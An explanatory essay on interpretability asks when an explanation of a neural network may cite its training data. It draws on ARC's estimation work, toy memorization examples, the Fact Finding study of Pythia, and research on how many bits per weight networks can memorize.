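Estimating the average output of random networks isn't a solved problem either, and ARC has started a public contest for better estimates. ARC also says that good methods for trained networks are hard to design, even when the networks are tiny. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the contest networks are now 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and entries close on 17 October 2026. The computing budget for each network is 2⁴¹ operations, enough to run it about 65,000 times, so a method has to beat roughly the precision of averaging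 that many runs.

### Does anyone have to understand the explanation?

ARC accepts that an accurate estimate of how often a network is right need not help a person understand how it works. It expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for people to fully understand, and writes that an explanation "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". The explanation may also be about as long as the list of weights. An algorithm would use it to calculate whatever people want to know, so ARC hesitates to call its approach interpretability.

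ARC's reason is that it mainly wants to know how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities would take about 3 million samples, whereas observing a single catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. People can use the result without following the analysis, provided they have good reason to trust the algorithm.

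This is a fair answer for that purpose, but it doesn't meet Ayonrinde and Jaburi's demand for explanations that help someone understand. ARC's measures exclude the recipe, but an explanation that satisfies them may still not make sense to anyone. In the small cases, people found explanations that met both demands. The account of the ten-weight network predicts its error rate and also lets a reader build a better network by hand.

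Neither is available yet for large networks. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, points out in *Returning to ARC* that researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves simple mathematical problems but can't predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. He is confident that an explanation exists, but thinks it more likely than not that finding such explanations is much harder than training the networks. He gives about a 10% chance that ARC will reach its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

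## When may an explanation refer to the training data?

A programmer can understand the program behind a telephone directory without knowing any of the numbers in it. The program looks up a name and prints the number stored beside it. Language models also hold a huge number of unrelated facts, and an explanation of how a model works shouldn't have to list them all. It could refer to the training data instead, since the data contain these facts. This can be a fair way to shorten the explanation, but it can also replace the explanation with the recipe for training the model.

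To tell the difference, it helps to split the account into two parts. The *mechanism* is how the network stores and retrieves facts, and the *contents* are the facts it holds. Only the description of the contents may use the dataset:

cost = L(mechanism) + L(contents | D)

where L is the description length in bits. If the description of the mechanism could use the dataset too, the training code would often be the shortest way to give it.

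Lillicrap and Kording's *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* makes a similar split between principles and data. Their principles determine how facts get into a network, while the mechanism here is what happens in the finished network when someone asks for a fact.

### Ten thousand cities

Suppose the training data give the home city of each of 20,000 people. There are 1,024 possible cities, so naming one takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The network has learned the cities of 10,000 of these people.

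| What the reader already has | What the account must add | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The names of the 10,000 people | Their cities | 100,000 |
| The names of all 20,000 | Which 10,000 the network learned, and their cities | about 120,000 |
| The dataset | Which 10,000 the network learned | about 20,000 |
| The dataset, for a network that learned everyone | The word "all" | almost none |

The 20,000 bits are one yes or no for each person. An exact count of the possible choices of 10,000 people would save only about 7 bits. If the mechanism takes 5,000 bits to describe, it does so in every row, and in the last row it makes up nearly the whole account.

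Here the dataset is used only as a reference. A city register printed long after the training would shorten the explanation just as much if it listed the same people, so the reduction in length doesn't depend on the data having caused the weights.

A pattern in what the network learned can shorten the 20,000-bit list further. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) gives a formula that predicts factual recall from a model's size and a topic's frequency. If a rule based on how often people appear in the text were correct for 90% of them, listing the exceptions would take about 9,400 bits. A program that trains the network and tests it on everyone would also identify the 10,000 people. At 10 kilobytes, or 80,000 bits, that program is longer than the list, though it would be shorter than a list for millions of people. Even then, it wouldn't shorten the description of the mechanism.

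The network also outputs a city for each of the 10,000 people it hasn't learned. The dataset contains their real cities but not the network's wrong answers. If the network always outputs the most common city for these people, the account of the mechanism needs one more sentence. If the wrong answers follow no known pattern, listing them takes about 100,000 more bits, and having the dataset barely reduces that number.

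### Two networks with the same answers

Suppose two networks both output the correct home city for the same 10,000 people. Network A has one neuron for each person. The person's name activates that neuron, which raises the score of the right city. In network B, each city has a number from 0 to 1,023, and ten neurons represent the binary digits of that number, worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512. If Anna lives in city 5, her name activates the neurons worth 4 and 1.

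"The network names Anna's city because the training data contained it" is equally true of both networks, so it cites the data without explaining how either one works. A *comparison test* identifies such empty citations by checking whether an account differs for two networks that hold the same facts but retrieve them differently. An account that only gets the answers right has what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness, which can't distinguish A from B because they give the same answers.

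A *damage test* checks whether the account predicts what happens when someone removes a part. In network A, removing one neuron affects one person. In network B, removing the neuron worth 4 changes the answer for everyone whose city number includes a 4, which is about 5,000 people if they are spread evenly over the cities. Anna's answer changes from city 5 to city 1. Predicting this change requires both parts of the account, because the mechanism implies that the number drops by 4 and the dataset gives Anna's original city number, 5. The dataset alone isn't enough because it doesn't imply that the network has such a neuron.

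Predicting *whose* city network A loses takes more information. If the neurons are in no particular order, matching 10,000 neurons to 10,000 people takes log₂(10,000!) ≈ 118,000 bits, which is more than the cities themselves take. The dataset doesn't help, because it contains no information about neurons. An account can leave out this matching and still predict that each neuron affects exactly one person, so it should specify which predictions it is meant to make.

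Real networks are harder to test, partly because they can recall the same fact through several mechanisms. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how language models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add to the score of the right answer. Removing one of them may therefore leave the answer unchanged, even though it normally contributes.

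Changing a fact by editing certain weights doesn't prove that the fact was stored in them, either. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes evidence that researchers can change a fact by editing weights outside the place where causal tracing locates it. Causal tracing disturbs the input, then restores the network's internal signals one at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Such an edit may work by adding a stronger signal that overrides the original. An explanation therefore also needs to predict an edit's side effects, such as which other answers change.

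### Fifteen hundred athletes

The best-known attempt to find the mechanism behind stored facts mostly failed. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) examined how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion weights, produces the correct sport for each of 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. The facts themselves were already known, and with three possible sports, listing them takes at most 1,500 × log₂ 3 ≈ 2,400 bits.

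The researchers removed parts of the model and checked what still worked. They traced the lookup to five of its MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately and have about 50,000 neurons in total. After these layers, a weighted sum of the model's internal signals is enough to identify the sport. But the researchers could not work out how the neurons get from a name to a sport. No single layer did it alone, and they ruled out that the neurons recognize each full name in a single step.

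The team at Google DeepMind later argued that this kind of failure was to be expected. They distinguish *macrofeatures*, which many examples have in common, from *microfeatures*, which belong to a single example or a few closely related ones. A network that recognizes images can use macrofeatures such as edges. In pure memorization, no available macrofeature helps. Many athletes are called George, but that gives little indication of their sport. One can always describe a neuron by its response to each person, for example

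3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

but this is just a lookup table for one neuron. The output is a sum of many such tables, and training has adjusted them so that the right sport comes out on top. The team concluded that the usual method, which divides a computation into steps with recognizable meanings, can't get any further than writing out the table.

The argument is convincing about the intermediate steps, but it doesn't rule out an account of the mechanism. Names are also the only information available to networks A and B, and one can still describe how each is organized. The team allows that, for instance, each neuron might be a weak predictor whose errors are unrelated to the others', so that adding up thousands of predictions gives the right answer. But whenever they refuted one such hypothesis, many similar ones remained, often harder to refute.

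They recommended treating the early layers as a table and studying the signals it outputs. This account only partly passes the damage test. It correctly predicts that destroying the five layers destroys the model's knowledge of which sports these athletes play, but it doesn't predict which athletes the model would get wrong if a particular neuron were missing.

Another approach is to build the storage instead of searching for it. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) calculate the weights of an MLP from a chosen list of facts. The model outputs those facts with "no retraining required". This cleanly separates the mechanism, which is the method of construction, from the contents, which are the listed facts, and one can replace the list without changing the method. The construction program is also a kind of recipe, but unlike training code, it specifies what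 the weights are for.

Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) adds that, in favourable cases, the number of bits needed for F facts grows as F log F. No method can improve on this growth rate, since picking one of F possible answers for each of F facts takes F log₂ F bits.

Trained networks may store facts differently from hand-designed ones. In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, Boris the Brave (2025) trained a simple model on a table of random bits, and it learned about 2 bits per weight. The best design he could build by hand held only 1.58, so he concluded that he couldn't explain exactly how the trained model works. The same comparison is a useful check on any proposed mechanism. If a network built to use that mechanism holds less than the trained one, as his did by about a fifth, the explanation is incomplete.

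### When a lookup table is good enough

ARC considers whether a lookup table can explain how a network memorizes facts. By surprise accounting, the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. An explanation that uses the way the network generalizes may have a lower total.

If 10,000 people are scattered at random over 1,024 cities, listing each person's city takes 100,000 bits, and no general rule can shorten the list. The list can be shortened if there are 1,000 surnames, each with a typical city, and 60% of people live in the city typical of their surname. Listing the typical cities then takes 10,000 bits, marking who follows the rule takes about 9,700, and giving the cities of the 4,000 exceptions takes 40,000, for a total of about 60,000 bits.

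Google DeepMind's team calls such cases *memorization with rules of thumb*. Their example is English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but a speaker has to memorize "children". They expect that researchers can find the rule inside a network, but that the exceptions will remain a lookup table. They also admit that matching athletes to sports wasn't pure memorization, since a last name alone gives some information about the sport.

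But a shorter list of the facts isn't necessarily a better account of the network, because the network might store all 10,000 cities separately without using surnames. One can test this by asking about new people with familiar surnames. If the network uses the rule, it will tend to output the typical city for each surname.

Some networks contain a lookup table. Graphcore Research's *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* describes Engram, an extension of the transformer that stores and retrieves entries from a massive table while the model runs. For that component, "it looks up the entry" correctly describes the mechanism, and an explanation only needs to add what the entries contain. Being able to write a table for an ordinary network is little evidence of how it computes, since one can write a table for any network if the list of inputs is finite.

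### How much fits into the weights

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorization by compression. They compare the trained network with a reference model that has learned the general patterns in the same kind of text. If the reference model gives a training sentence a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ and the trained network gives it 2⁻¹⁰, the trained network can encode the sentence in 30 fewer bits, and those 30 bits count as memorized. A correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" wouldn't count as memorized if the reference model can do the calculation too.

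To find the maximum number of bits a network can memorize, they trained networks of 100,000 to 20 million weights on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence therefore contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information, and there is no pattern to learn. As they added sequences, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a list of weights don't store training data. These figures are lower limits, since training might miss weights that would memorize more.

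Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels, using much the same method. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits with larger sets of random facts in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured 1 bit per weight when each fact occurred 100 times in training and 2 bits when it occurred 1,000 times. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of test, with invented biographies that contain about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. At 2 bits per weight, each biography takes up about 24 weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses such figures to estimate a model's size from the number of facts it stores.

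If Olmo 3 can also store 3.6 bits per weight, its 7 billion weights can hold about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, which is less than a thousandth of the size of its compressed training text. That is still enough for 2.5 billion facts of 10 bits each, too many for a readable explanation to list. If explanations could not refer to the data at all, every explanation of such a model would be too long to read, even if the model's mechanism was simple.

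Deciding which facts belong on the list is also difficult. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on large amounts of real text, the networks completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages outside it. A correct completion therefore doesn't show that the network stored the passage, since it may have predicted the likely continuation.

They found that networks memorize until they are full and only then begin to generalize, perhaps because they have to share information between examples to save space. But lack of space can't be the only reason networks generalize. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113. Storing the answers to its training sums takes about 26,000 bits, and at 3.6 bits per weight the network had room for about 30 times as much, yet it still went from memorizing sums to adding angles.

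### Facts and rules in the same weights

Mechanism and contents seem easiest to separate in the networks that Basareh and colleagues trained. They trained a one-layer transformer on made-up facts of the form "subject, relation, object" and looked for the smallest version that could learn them all. For 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, that version has about 316,000 weights in a table with one row for each entity or relation, and only 4,617 weights outside it. But the table can't simply be taken for the contents and the rest for the mechanism, because a row isn't a list of facts about its entity. The same row is used whenever the entity is a subject or an object, and the other weights determine how the rows combine. Training adjusted all the weights together, so replacing the 4,617 would probably destroy the facts even if the table stayed intact.

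Facts can also depend on one another. In one of Basareh and colleagues' datasets, every relation works in both directions, as with siblings. In another, a third of the facts follow from the rest, much as a mother's mother is a grandmother. These datasets needed smaller networks than random facts did, so the networks apparently used the regularities. However, when they tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, all three kinds of data needed networks of the same size. Two networks could therefore give the same answers about grandmothers, one by combining facts and the other by storing each answer. A damage test could distinguish them, because changing the stored mother of one person should also change the answer for that person's grandmother in the first network but not in the second.

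*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) tries to separate memorized material from general abilities in language models. It sorts directions of weight change by curvature, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 examples, and another has 100 for five of them and zero for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.05. A direction that many examples rely on therefore has a high average curvature, while one that matters only to a few memorized passages is nearly flat on average. Removing the flat directions suppressed memorized text better than a strong method designed for that purpose.

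Arithmetic relied on components more like those used for memorized text than those used for other text, while logical reasoning showed the opposite pattern. This could mean that the models memorize many sums, or that they calculate with precise machinery that few training examples need. The paper warns that unusual directions may contain sophisticated structure instead of memorized material, so a component that few examples use isn't necessarily a stored fact.

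A reference to the dataset can make a false account very short. "The network looks up the sum in a table copied from its training data" is one sentence, and the table adds no length if the dataset is already given. For the network that adds modulo 113, this account was roughly right after 1,400 passes through the data and wrong after 10,000, but its length hadn't changed. In between, the same weights held the memorized sums and a growing ability to add angles. The account that describes adding angles is longer, so description length alone would favour the table at every stage.

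We can decide whether an explanation may refer to the training data by testing the network. A table of the training sums can't explain why the network correctly answers sums that weren't in the table, or why removing one frequency affects every sum at once. So an explanation may refer to the data for an answer only if there is evidence that the network retrieves that answer. If the network calculates the answer, the explanation has to include the method and count the method's full length as part of its own.
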